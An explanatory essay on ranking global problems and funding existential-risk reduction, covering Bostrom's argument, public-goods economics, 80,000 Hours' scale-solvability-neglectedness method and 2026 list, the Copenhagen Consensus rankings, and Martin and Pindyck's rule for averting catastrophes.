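# Ranking the world's most pressing problems and funding existential-risk work before advanced AI arrives

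## What a priority list and an existential-risk fund are

A priority list is a published ranking of problems, or of solutions to them, by how much good would come from extra effort on each. An existential-risk fund is a pool of money for work that lowers the chance of human extinction or another disaster from which civilisation could never recover. Philosophers, economists and charities have argued for one or the other. Some want both, and want the money in place before advanced AI arrives. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research.

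Money for preventing disasters is scarce, so funders need a way to tell where the next sum will do most good. A priority list can guide that choice, and a fund would pay for the salaries and laboratories needed to act on it. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, places the risks of advanced AI at the top of the world's problems. Yet it estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (making AI systems do what their designers intend, and keeping them under human command). For many other risks, the number is in the tens.

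The deadline comes from the top entry on that list. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report written with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, describes hard technical problems in designing accident-free AI. If a superintelligence (a system better than people at every relevant intellectual task) existed before anyone had solved these problems, it could threaten humanity's survival. On that view, money spent afterwards would come too late to reduce this risk. Forecasters disagree widely about when superintelligence might arrive, and someone who thinks it is distant can still want the list and the fund but see them as less urgent.

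### Two kinds of risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as any risk of humanity's premature extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. One example is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, which happens once every 100 million years on average, according to the Global Priorities Project. The second half of the definition covers a disaster that leaves some people alive but unable ever to rebuild society, and it might also cover a worldwide tyranny that nothing could overthrow.

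A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the most extreme risks of this kind. Some climate models suggest that a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons would darken the sky enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation. The Global Priorities Project thinks that figure may be pessimistic and that such a war is unlikely to cause human extinction.

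Researchers disagree about where the larger class begins. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, collected several thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković once suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation, a charity, set the threshold at 10% of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by one count and perhaps 20 million by the highest, so it may meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the other two. Even the 1918 influenza, at the top estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive, so a fund whose charter used the 10% threshold would have to treat a repeat of it as outside its remit.

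### Bostrom's argument for priority

Bostrom's 2013 paper is the usual starting point for the claim that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. He measures a risk's seriousness by its scope (how many people it affects), severity (how badly it affects them) and probability. So if two risks are equally probable, one that would end the whole human future outranks one that would not.

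To show how large the gap is he borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit supposed, see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could carry on a history that might last another billion years. (This assumes that the survivors would recover, which is not certain.)

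Bostrom then estimates the size of the loss. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be about 10^16 future lives. Reducing the chance of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point (one in 100 million) would therefore have an expected gain of 100 million lives. This is his most conservative estimate. Others, which allow for space settlement and minds running on computers, go as high as 10^52 lives. He concludes that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok and offers it as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

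The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Anyone who thinks there is no duty to bring new people into being can reject the 10^16 figure. The calculation also relies on reasoning about very small chances of very large values, which Bostrom admits has unresolved problems. Even someone who accepts his theory of value would need separate evidence that a particular project would reduce risk, because the calculation shows only what a reduction would be worth.

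*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, makes a more modest case that counts only people now alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. This supports spending a great deal on a risk of that size, but not the view that the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs every ordinary good, which depends on counting people who do not yet exist.

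### Why so little money goes to prevention

The case for reducing existential risk could be at least partly right even though governments and markets have not acted on it. Much of the reason they haven't is that reducing this risk is what economists call a global public good. Nobody can exclude a country that hasn't paid, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others.

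*Global Public Goods* (2023) explains that the right amount of such a good is the amount at which the cost of one more unit equals what all its users together would pay for that unit. But each user considers only its own benefit. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens costs $100 million and would be worth $20 million to each of 20 countries. The total benefit would be $400 million, four times the cost, but no country would gain by building it alone. Within a country, the government can tax everyone to fund such a project. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) points out that there is no world government to provide cuts in greenhouse gases, and that between 1995 and 2013 sovereign states tried to negotiate binding targets among themselves, which amounts to leaving a public good to private provision.

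This tendency is strong but has exceptions. Nearly every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals that came into force in 1989, although no central body enforces it. Some risks do not need a treaty. Bostrom observes that any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence that protects everyone. Free riding does the most damage where a single defector can undo the work of all the others, as in an arms race.

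The problem is worse because future generations, who would receive most of the benefit of avoiding extinction, can't vote or pay for it. Even a world government answerable to everyone alive would therefore tend to spend too little on their behalf.

People also judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an instance of it, and nobody can recall an extinction. They don't respond much to the number of lives at stake either. In a 1992 experiment that the Global Priorities Project cites, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88.

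Taking the danger seriously may not fix this. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that people who come to believe in extinction risk grow more impatient. Everyone discounts the future somewhat because they may not live to see it. Parents can partly make up for that by having children who will, but extinction would kill the children too. For a family line of constant size, the model's yearly discount rate equals the yearly probability of extinction. The higher that probability, the less people value future benefits, including those of preventing extinction.

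This effect is slight at a 0.1% yearly risk, the figure the British government's Stern Review on climate change used, because a benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its value. At 2% a year, it keeps about 13%. The derivation also holds the risk constant, but prevention aims to lower it, and a lower risk makes every later year worth more. The paradox is a reason for concern about very high risks, but it is not yet based on observations of how anyone behaves.

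The evidence on voters is better, though it concerns ordinary disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, not for preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Relief mostly goes to individuals as direct payments, while preparedness pays for flood defences and training that make disasters smaller than they would have been, possibly under a later president.

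Voters may still support prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found large majorities in two national surveys for spending more on it, even at the expense of relief or with higher taxes. Their samples were not random, but the results are consistent with actual votes, in which ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. This finding and the earlier one could both be true if voters like prevention but seldom hear that a politician has paid for any. In that case, a fund's publicity would matter nearly as much as its budget. However, both studies deal with storms, floods and epidemics, which voters have seen, and support for defences against those may not extend to a danger without precedent.

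### Ranking by the next dollar

A priority list ranks the world's problems by how much an extra person or dollar can achieve, rather than by total harm, so the deadliest problem isn't necessarily first. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd therefore looks for problems that are big but also solvable and neglected.

An invented example shows how much the two rankings can differ. Disease A kills 5 million people a year, and governments already spend $20 billion a year fighting it. The cheap treatments have reached nearly everyone who needs them, so another $100 million would save 10,000 lives, at $10,000 each. Disease B kills 200,000 people a year, and almost nobody works on it, so another $100 million would save 40,000 lives, at $2,500 each. Disease A kills 25 times as many people but ranks second, because the same additional money would save only a quarter as many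 lives.

The order holds only for the next dollar. Suppose that A saves 10,000 lives per $100 million, while the first $100 million spent on B saves 40,000 and each further $100 million saves half as many as the one before. The third $100 million spent on B then saves no more lives than it would if spent on A, and the fourth saves fewer. A fund that gave $1 billion to B, the top entry on the list, would save about 80,000 lives. If it gave B the first $200 million and A the rest, it would save about 140,000, assuming that returns on A hold steady. So besides the order, a fund needs some idea of how quickly returns on each problem fall as spending rises, and a fresh estimate once the money has been spent.

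A ranker can put existential risks on the same scale by using expected deaths instead of recorded ones. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points prevents, on average, 800,000 deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If the ranker also counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same cut saves an average of a trillion lives, so the estimated value of a project depends on whose lives the ranker counts.

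The method's weakness is that its key quantity is the hardest to observe. Nobody can count the extinctions that a research grant prevented in the way that health officials can count deaths from disease A. Bostrom feared that new money would therefore tend to go to minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study.

### Money before the harm

Reactive funders wait for a disaster or an application before they spend. In responding to Covid-19, for example, the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and only after the virus had appeared. This approach has some merit for recurring disasters, because the need is clear and people can learn from each one, but it fails when the first disaster leaves no survivors.

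In proactive funding, a funder commits money before harm occurs and seeks out or creates projects instead of waiting for applications. The proposal *.01% Fund*, for instance, describes a funder soliciting research and start-up ventures that could, if all went well, cut existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom argues for a proactive approach but warns that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts to reduce risk could increase it.

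Anyone who sets up a priority list or a fund has to decide who ranks the problems, who pays and what conditions release the money. A problem's rank can depend heavily on who does the ranking. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes this century at 1 in 10,000, whereas Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation at as much as 1 in 6. These are not quite the same event, but a donor who read only Ord would treat volcanoes very differently from one who read only Cassidy and Mani. The effort behind a ranking also varies. Rethink Priorities, a research group, spent roughly 100 hours cutting about 300 ideas for reducing existential risk to a shorter list of projects, with between a few minutes and an hour on each idea.

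A private donor can start funding immediately but can also stop at any time. Governments have far more money but face the free-rider problem described above, so Hauke Hillebrandt proposes an international agreement under which countries would spend 1% of GDP on reducing global risks. A fund might release its money when a committee decides to, on a set date, or after a measurable event such as an outbreak of a certain size. If it can pay out only after people have begun to die, it is a reactive fund, even if donors committed the money well in advance.

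## The 80,000 Hours list of the world's most pressing problems

80,000 Hours publishes its list for people who are choosing a career, so it tries to work out where one more person would do the most good. A funder can ask the same question about one more dollar. Because the answer is hard to estimate directly, 80,000 Hours splits it into three factors that are easier to judge separately. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-making foundation, created the first version of this method, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

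### The three-factor formula

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the amount of good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on the resources a problem already has. If it gets $1 million a year, an extra dollar raises its resources by a millionth, but if it gets $1 billion, the same dollar raises them by only a billionth. Multiplying the three factors gives:

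(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of someone's work.

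*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation used to score solvability qualitatively, so the units did not fit together as neatly. It adopted the doubling definition when it rewrote its method. Doubling resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, but only 1% from a slow one.

Here is an example with two real problems. All the numbers are invented.

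| | Road crashes | Lead poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life gained by solving it | 10 million a year | 1 million a year |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 2% | 5% |
| Current spending | $2 billion a year | $10 million a year |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.05% | 10% |
| Healthy years gained from an extra $1 million | 100 | 5,000 |

For lead poisoning, an extra $1 million is a tenth of a doubling in spending, so it solves a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, of a problem worth 1 million healthy years. That comes to 5,000 healthy years. For road crashes, the same money is one two-thousandth of a doubling and solves 0.001% of a problem worth 10 million healthy years, which comes to 100 healthy years. Lead poisoning is a tenth of the size, but the money does 50 times as much good there, almost entirely because so little is already being spent on it.

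Real estimates vary so much that 80,000 Hours converts them to a logarithmic scale, where every two points represent a factor of ten and scores are added instead of multiplied. In the example, lead poisoning scores 2 points lower on scale, 0.8 higher on solvability and 4.6 higher on neglectedness, so its total is 3.4 points higher, a fiftyfold advantage. The organisation calls a gap of 3 or less a close call and is reasonably confident in the order only when the gap is at least 4, a hundredfold difference, so the example falls slightly short.

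The method also assumes that returns diminish, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. In that case, the first tenth of a doubling achieves more than a tenth of the result, and the extra $1 million for lead poisoning would gain about 6,900 healthy years rather than 5,000, a difference that is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

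The scores do not determine the final order either. In the online discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, Arden, the organisation's website director, explained that one person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation. Staff combine these views using their judgement, not a formula. 80,000 Hours relies mainly on people who work on AI, existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. One of these advisers, Coefficient Giving, has also been 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

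### How AI reached the top

80,000 Hours' founders started with global poverty in 2009. Someone on the American poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people, so 80,000 Hours reasoned that money should go about 20 times as far in helping those people. Choosing the best health programmes over average ones might multiply the benefit by another five, making it 100 times that of typical social programmes in rich countries. As a rough check, the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, while agencies in rich countries often spend over $1 million to save one.

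80,000 Hours then looked for a larger group that got even less help. By its figures, around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, and philanthropists spend about $400 million a year trying to end the practice. One campaign to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens cost about $85 million over ten years and spared around 1 billion birds, at less than nine cents each. How far this work outranks helping people depends on how much weight animal suffering should have, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the comparison is philosophically controversial.

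Future generations are an even larger group, and concern for them led the organisation to existential risk. It decided against climate change, which had seemed the natural candidate, for two reasons. First, the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are extremely damaging, but even 6°C of warming would leave most of the Earth habitable. On a pessimistic estimate, climate change would cut world output by 30%, but with growth of 2.5% a year people would still be about four times richer in 75 years than they are now. Second, climate change attracts far more money than the alternatives.

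Engineered pandemics seem deadlier and more neglected than nuclear war. 80,000 Hours thinks a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people this century is about as likely as a large nuclear war, and that an engineered one could kill over 90% of humanity. It also considers the problem unusually solvable. Laboratories could sequence genetic material in wastewater to spot new pathogens as they spread, and governments could stockpile protective equipment for essential workers.

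AI moved to the top of the list in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. 80,000 Hours argued that creating machines more intelligent than people would be one of the biggest events in history and affect every later generation, and that almost nobody was working on the dangers.

The published lists show a less orderly progression. 80,000 Hours had already written about AI in 2013, the year before it published its first list, *Which cause is most effective?* (2014). That list opened with research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, and put global catastrophic risks third. It scored each cause from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Catastrophic risks got 4, 2 and 5, while global health got 2, 5 and 3, so their totals differed by only one point.

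Two years later, the 2016 ranking rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Some of the increase in the gap must come from the scoring, because the earlier marks from 1 to 5, even multiplied together, allowed a ratio of at most 125.

Two more recent revisions produced most of today's order. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) added factory farming to the top problems and moved climate change down beside global health. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the use of AI to seize power, near the top, and merged nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict. It also removed priorities research, promoting effective altruism and improving institutions. 80,000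 Hours still values that work but found it confusing to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves.

### The list in 2026

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed the problems in this order:

1. AI systems that gain power while their aims conflict with human values
2. People using AI to seize or entrench power
3. Catastrophic pandemics

A group of five newer problems followed: the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human control through economic and military competition, AI tools for better decisions, the governance of space, and the use of AI to create new weapons. The problems ranked below these were great power war, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, easily preventable diseases in poor countries, and climate change. In August 2026 the organisation's career guide gave the same order and described the top three as "nearly tied".

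Estimates of how many people work on each problem explain much of the order. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which is close to Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety researchers. Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of any kind. Only tens of people focus directly on stopping someone from using AI to concentrate power, and only a handful study how to treat digital minds. Millions work on climate change or global health. For pandemics, 80,000 Hours estimates spending instead of staff, with $1–2 billion a year going to preventing engineered ones.

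The lower half of the list is less current than the upper half. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can). It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to that transition, so its views on malaria or factory farming come mainly from past research.

### How well the method holds up

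Many of the scores are guesses that can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Spending on pandemics is one of the easier things to measure, yet 80,000 Hours' own estimates of how neglected they are differ by that much. In its career guide, it concludes that pandemics are at least five times more neglected than climate change, while in its list the ratio is 500. The difference seems to depend on whether climate spending includes private investment in things such as clean energy. It amounts to four points on the logarithmic scale, which by the organisation's own rule is enough to confidently rank one of two otherwise tied problems above the other.

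Scale is even harder to assess. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why AI ranked above factory farming. 80,000 Hours replied that it rated the two similarly for neglectedness and solvability but thought AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger. It put the chance of a severe, perhaps existential, AI catastrophe within 100 years at something like 10%. If the true chance were 0.1%, AI's scale would be only 1 to 10 times larger.

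80,000 Hours doesn't take its scores literally. They sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, which 80,000 Hours says it doesn't believe, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on an unpromising problem can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. It therefore moderates the scores using common sense and other evidence. That is sensible, but outsiders can't reproduce the final order because nobody has written down how much to moderate them.

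Multiplying the factors can also exaggerate the differences between problems. If each of the three factors varied independently by a factor of 100, problems could differ by a factor of a million. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be less solvable, which narrows the range, but it still thinks large differences remain. It suggests that work on AI is plausibly 100 times more effective than work on global health. Logarithmic returns would produce that ratio if the two problems had equal scale and solvability and AI received 1% of the resources that global health does. AI's greater scale would raise the ratio and its lower solvability would reduce it, so 100 is an attempt to balance these effects.

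The formula breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because any spending at all would be an infinite proportional increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The formula also suits some kinds of work badly. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so the last dollar of a research programme may matter as much as the first. The organisation handles such cases by using expected value, treating a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain. This works for a single gamble, but it doesn't help much when success requires a minimum amount of effort that one extra person can't supply.

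A problem may also be neglected because it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, and expects hopeless problems to score low on solvability. It gives ageing as an example. Almost two-thirds of ill health results from ageing in some way, but few institutes study the underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. By contrast, the organisation thinks people neglect future generations through lack of concern rather than lack of opportunity.

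This defence depends on scoring solvability well, and 80,000 Hours says solvability is usually the hardest factor to score. The lowest score on the published scale is also for problems where doubling the resources would solve 0.01% of the problem. If the true figure were 0.0001%, someone who used that score would overrate the problem a hundredfold.

A problem's difficulty can matter differently to a large fund than to an individual. *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, an essay by someone who coached people for 80,000 Hours, compares two views of the same risk. On one view, each of the first hundred people to work on it would be incredibly useful and anyone after them would add nothing. On the other, each person would achieve less, but the work could absorb a million people. The first view makes the risk look better to someone choosing a career, while the second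 justifies an effort 10,000 times as large. A list for individuals could therefore mislead a large funder about where most of its money should go.

Funders also pay for projects, not problems. The boundaries of a problem are partly a matter of choice, and 80,000 Hours admits that a narrow one usually scores better. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", so anyone with a motive could improve a problem's rank by redefining it. Differences within a problem can also be as large as those between problems. In the health data that first persuaded the founders, the best treatments were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. (This came from an analysis that contained errors, though the best treatments stayed far ahead after correction.)

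80,000 Hours says that comparing projects directly is better when the evidence exists, but often it doesn't, because nobody can predict what a piece of original research or a political campaign will achieve. The Copenhagen Consensus does compare solutions directly, ranking them by benefit per dollar. For careers, 80,000 Hours says that an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem, and the same advice would suit grant-makers.

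Finally, the order depends on whose lives count, though less than critics of longtermism (the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority) might expect. 80,000 Hours says that if it gave up its views on future generations, existential risk, the importance of AGI and speculative work, factory farming and global health would rise. If it also stopped counting animals, global health might come first. But if it ignored both future people and animals and still expected transformative AGI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top because of the danger to people alive now. So for someone who cares only about the present generation, the ranking depends mainly on how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

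80,000 Hours supports this with a calculation that leaves out future people. Suppose that 10,000 people could together reduce AI risk by 1%. On average, that would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, or 8,000 for each worker. The organisation thinks this is perhaps 20 times as many as someone would save over a career by earning money and giving it to global health. However, the figure of 80 million assumes a reduction of one percentage point. If the risk is 10% and the workers remove a hundredth of it, they save 8 million people, or 800 each, which is only about twice as many as through global health. The estimate of what 10,000 people could achieve is also only the guide's judgment of what is plausible.

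### Sandberg's different order

Careful people can use the same three factors and choose different priorities. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, wrote *Best problems to work on?* in response to an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours list, which he admired. The first of his own three priorities was improving what he calls collective epistemic systems, the ways a society gathers information, filters it and makes decisions. He thought better systems would help solve most other problems, few people were trying to design them, and many small improvements could add up. The 80,000 Hours list included a similar problem, institutional decision-making, until 2025.

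Sandberg's second priority was ageing, which kills 100,000 people a day and does not appear on the 80,000 Hours list. He and 80,000 Hours agree that the problem is huge and neglected, but disagree mostly about how solvable it is. 80,000 Hours emphasises how hard many scientists think it is. Sandberg replies that 20 years earlier people could claim that no treatment slowed ageing, but that enough laboratory examples now existed to refute this. He adds that turning them into medicine would take a lot of hard work.

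He ranked existential risk third on his list, and within that category he ranked nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. He thought nuclear war was the most probable current danger and that there was still time to find solutions to the biological ones. He added that AI might deserve first place for specialist groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which could do something about its neglect.

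AI has advanced a lot since he wrote, so he might order the risks differently now. The passage of time less easily explains why his list includes ageing and public reasoning, which are not among the problems 80,000 Hours now ranks. A fund that adopted his list would support laboratories working on ageing and research into better public decision-making.

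## The Copenhagen Consensus rankings of solutions by benefit per dollar

The Copenhagen Consensus ranks projects, mainly by benefit per dollar, whereas 80,000 Hours ranks problems and leaves its readers to find a good project within each one. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, organises the effort, which began in 2002. In 2004, 2008 and 2012 it gave a panel of prominent economists an imaginary budget and asked them how to do the most good with it, particularly for people in developing countries.

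### How the panel makes its list

Each round starts with ten broad challenges, such as hunger or armed conflict. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center, the organisers drew up the first round's list with a group of economists and also used focus groups. An expert on each challenge then writes a paper that proposes several solutions and estimates what each would cost and achieve. Two other specialists critique the paper, and the panel discusses it at length with all three.

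The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008) describes the remaining steps. The economists meet in private, and each ranks the proposals. The panel's list is based on the median of these rankings, so one enthusiast or sceptic can't move a proposal very far. The budget then goes to the proposals from the top of the list down until it runs out.

The panel's main guide is the benefit-cost ratio, which is the money value of a programme's benefits divided by its cost. Project Syndicate's *The Hungry Billion* puts the cost of supplying vitamins and minerals to 80% of the people of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa at about $347 million a year. This would yield $5 billion through higher future earnings and lower health spending. These figures give a ratio of about 14, or $14 of benefits per dollar spent.

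Other ratios depend on the dollar value assigned to a benefit that has no market price. The press release for the first round, Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004), put the cost of preventing 28 million cases of HIV/AIDS at $27 billion and the benefits at almost forty times as much. That is a cost of about $960 per case prevented and a benefit of a little under $39,000. Halving the value of an avoided case would reduce the ratio to just under 20.

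The panel counts only what it would cost to deliver a proposal once a government had agreed to it. It ignores how hard it would be to persuade a government to, say, lower its trade barriers. If the panel thinks there is too little information to judge a proposal, it doesn't rank it. In 2004 it discussed 38 proposals and ranked 17.

### The lists of 2004, 2008 and 2012

The 2004 panel had $50 billion to spend. It ranked HIV/AIDS control first, at $27 billion, and vitamins and minerals for malnourished people second, at $12 billion. Free trade came third because it would bring up to $2.4 trillion a year at very little cost, and malaria control came fourth, at $13 billion. These sums add up to $52 billion, slightly over the budget. The panel ranked three climate policies last and rated them all "bad". They were two versions of a carbon tax and the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited richer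 countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

In 2008 the panel ranked 30 proposals with a budget of $75 billion over four years. Vitamin A and zinc for children came first, at $60 million a year for about 140 million children. A world trade agreement came second, and adding iron and iodine to food came third. The money ran out at number 13, tuberculosis treatment, which got $419 million of the $1 billion a year it needed. Research into low-carbon energy came 14th and just missed funding, while cutting emissions without any research came last.

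A proposal's rank had little to do with how much money it received. The top six proposals of 2008 together cost $1.4 billion a year. Three others (cheaper schooling, better schooling for girls and support for women's reproductive role) received $15.4 billion, or 82% of the budget. HIV prevention fell to 19th place, which Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* attributes to progress made since 2004.

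The 2012 round also had a budget of $75 billion over four years, but a smaller panel of five economists, four of them Nobel laureates. According to Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus III*, they drew on 32 new research papers. A bundle of nutrition programmes came first, and boreholes with hand pumps came last among the 16 proposals that fit within the budget. Research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth came 12th. Curry's *Copenhagen Consensus 2012* (2012) reports that the panel thought this inexpensive research deserved some money, to explore the technology's costs, benefits and risks.

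The Center claims that its first two rounds directed significantly more money to HIV/AIDS and then to micronutrients, but donors had other reasons to fund both. Lomborg continued the approach in his 2023 book *Best Things First*, which recommends twelve policies.

### Objections and replies

The development economist Jeffrey Sachs objected that the panel consisted only of economists. Times Higher Education's *$50 billion*, an article defending the project, replies that the estimates already draw on the best models from the natural sciences, and that an economist can choose between fighting global warming and fighting disease, whereas a climatologist or a malaria expert can't. This is a fair answer on measurement, because a comparison needs a common unit. But the panel also has to decide how much a life is worth and how much the future matters, and training in economics doesn't settle either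 question.

The weight given to future benefits matters most for solutions that take a long time to work. Economists usually discount later benefits, and at 3% a year a benefit a century away keeps about 5% of its value. The benefits of vitamins exceed their cost within the lifetime of the child who takes them. A carbon tax imposes costs now for benefits that arrive over centuries, so a higher discount rate lowers its ranking even if nothing about the climate has changed.

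The climate results also depended on which policies the panel saw. In its 2004 statement, the Copenhagen Consensus panel agreed that global warming must be addressed but thought that cutting emissions too abruptly was needlessly expensive. It was interested in one critic's suggestion of a carbon tax that would start much lower and rise gradually, but left it unranked because it had not examined the idea in detail. In the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate*, a separate exercise with only climate proposals, the top four were research projects, two of them on cooling the planet artificially. The panels rejected particular climate policies and thought better of others, so it is too simple to say that climate came last.

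A small, fixed budget may also rule out big policies in advance. The *Times Higher Education* article puts the cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $150 billion a year, three times the whole 2004 budget. But the article also argues that Kyoto's costs exceeded its benefits, since it would only have delayed the warming expected for 2100 by six years. If that is right, a bigger budget wouldn't have helped Kyoto, though it would have helped proposals that were worth their cost but fell below the cut-off, such as low-carbon research in 2008.

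Another complaint is that the panel doesn't follow its own ratios. Kaare Fog, a reader commenting on Project Syndicate, pointed out that in 2012 the panel ranked water pumps 16th with a ratio below 3.4, ahead of green energy research with about 10 and family planning with between 90 and 150. Those two came 17th and 18th, so neither got any money. The panels had said that they also considered ethical urgency and whether a country's institutions could deliver a programme, which might explain some of the gap, but Fog found no sensible explanation for family planning's low rank. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the order from the published ratios, much as they can't reproduce the 80,000 Hours list from its scores.

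### Why catastrophes fit the method badly

None of the three rounds included AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics among its ten challenges. The rule about sparse information would probably have kept proposals against them from being ranked. In 2004 the panel agreed that civil wars were even more costly than people assumed, and that measures to prevent them would rank very high if anyone could be confident that they worked. It wasn't persuaded that the proposals would, so it ranked none of them. In 2008 it left out every proposal on terrorism for lack of evidence.

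This rule prevents spending based on wishful thinking, but it leaves a well-tested programme with modest benefits eligible for funding while an uncertain one with possibly enormous benefits gets nothing. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, is willing to guess the chance of success. For a disaster that has never happened, nobody can collect the evidence that the Copenhagen panels wanted.

Better evidence would not fix a problem with the ratio itself. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society shouldn't necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs. Funding whatever is worth more than it costs works for a project like a dam, which is too small to change a country's overall standard of living. Preventing a global catastrophe might take several per cent of all consumption, for ever. Paying for one such programme leaves people poorer today,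 so giving up more for another would hurt more. It also makes people richer in the future, which reduces the value of preventing a further loss.

Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen later unless someone averts them. People would consume 1 unit now and 1 unit later, but each catastrophe would halve later consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in the example is minus the sum of 1 ÷ consumption at the two dates, so a number closer to zero is better.

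- If people avert neither, they have 1 unit now and 0.25 later, and welfare is −5.
- If they avert one, they have 0.65 now and 0.325 later, and welfare is −4.62.
- If they avert both, they have 0.4225 at each date, and welfare is −4.73.

Each programme looks worthwhile by itself, because it costs only 35% of consumption and people would give up as much as 40% to avert one catastrophe. But once they have given up that 40%, they would give up only a third of what remains to avert the other. The best choice is to avert one and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

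### Martin and Pindyck's decision rule

The general rule covers any number of catastrophes that strike at random and can happen more than once. For each one, let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert it, and let τ be the share that averting it would actually cost. A third number, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The rule converts w and τ into a benefit B and a cost K:

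B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

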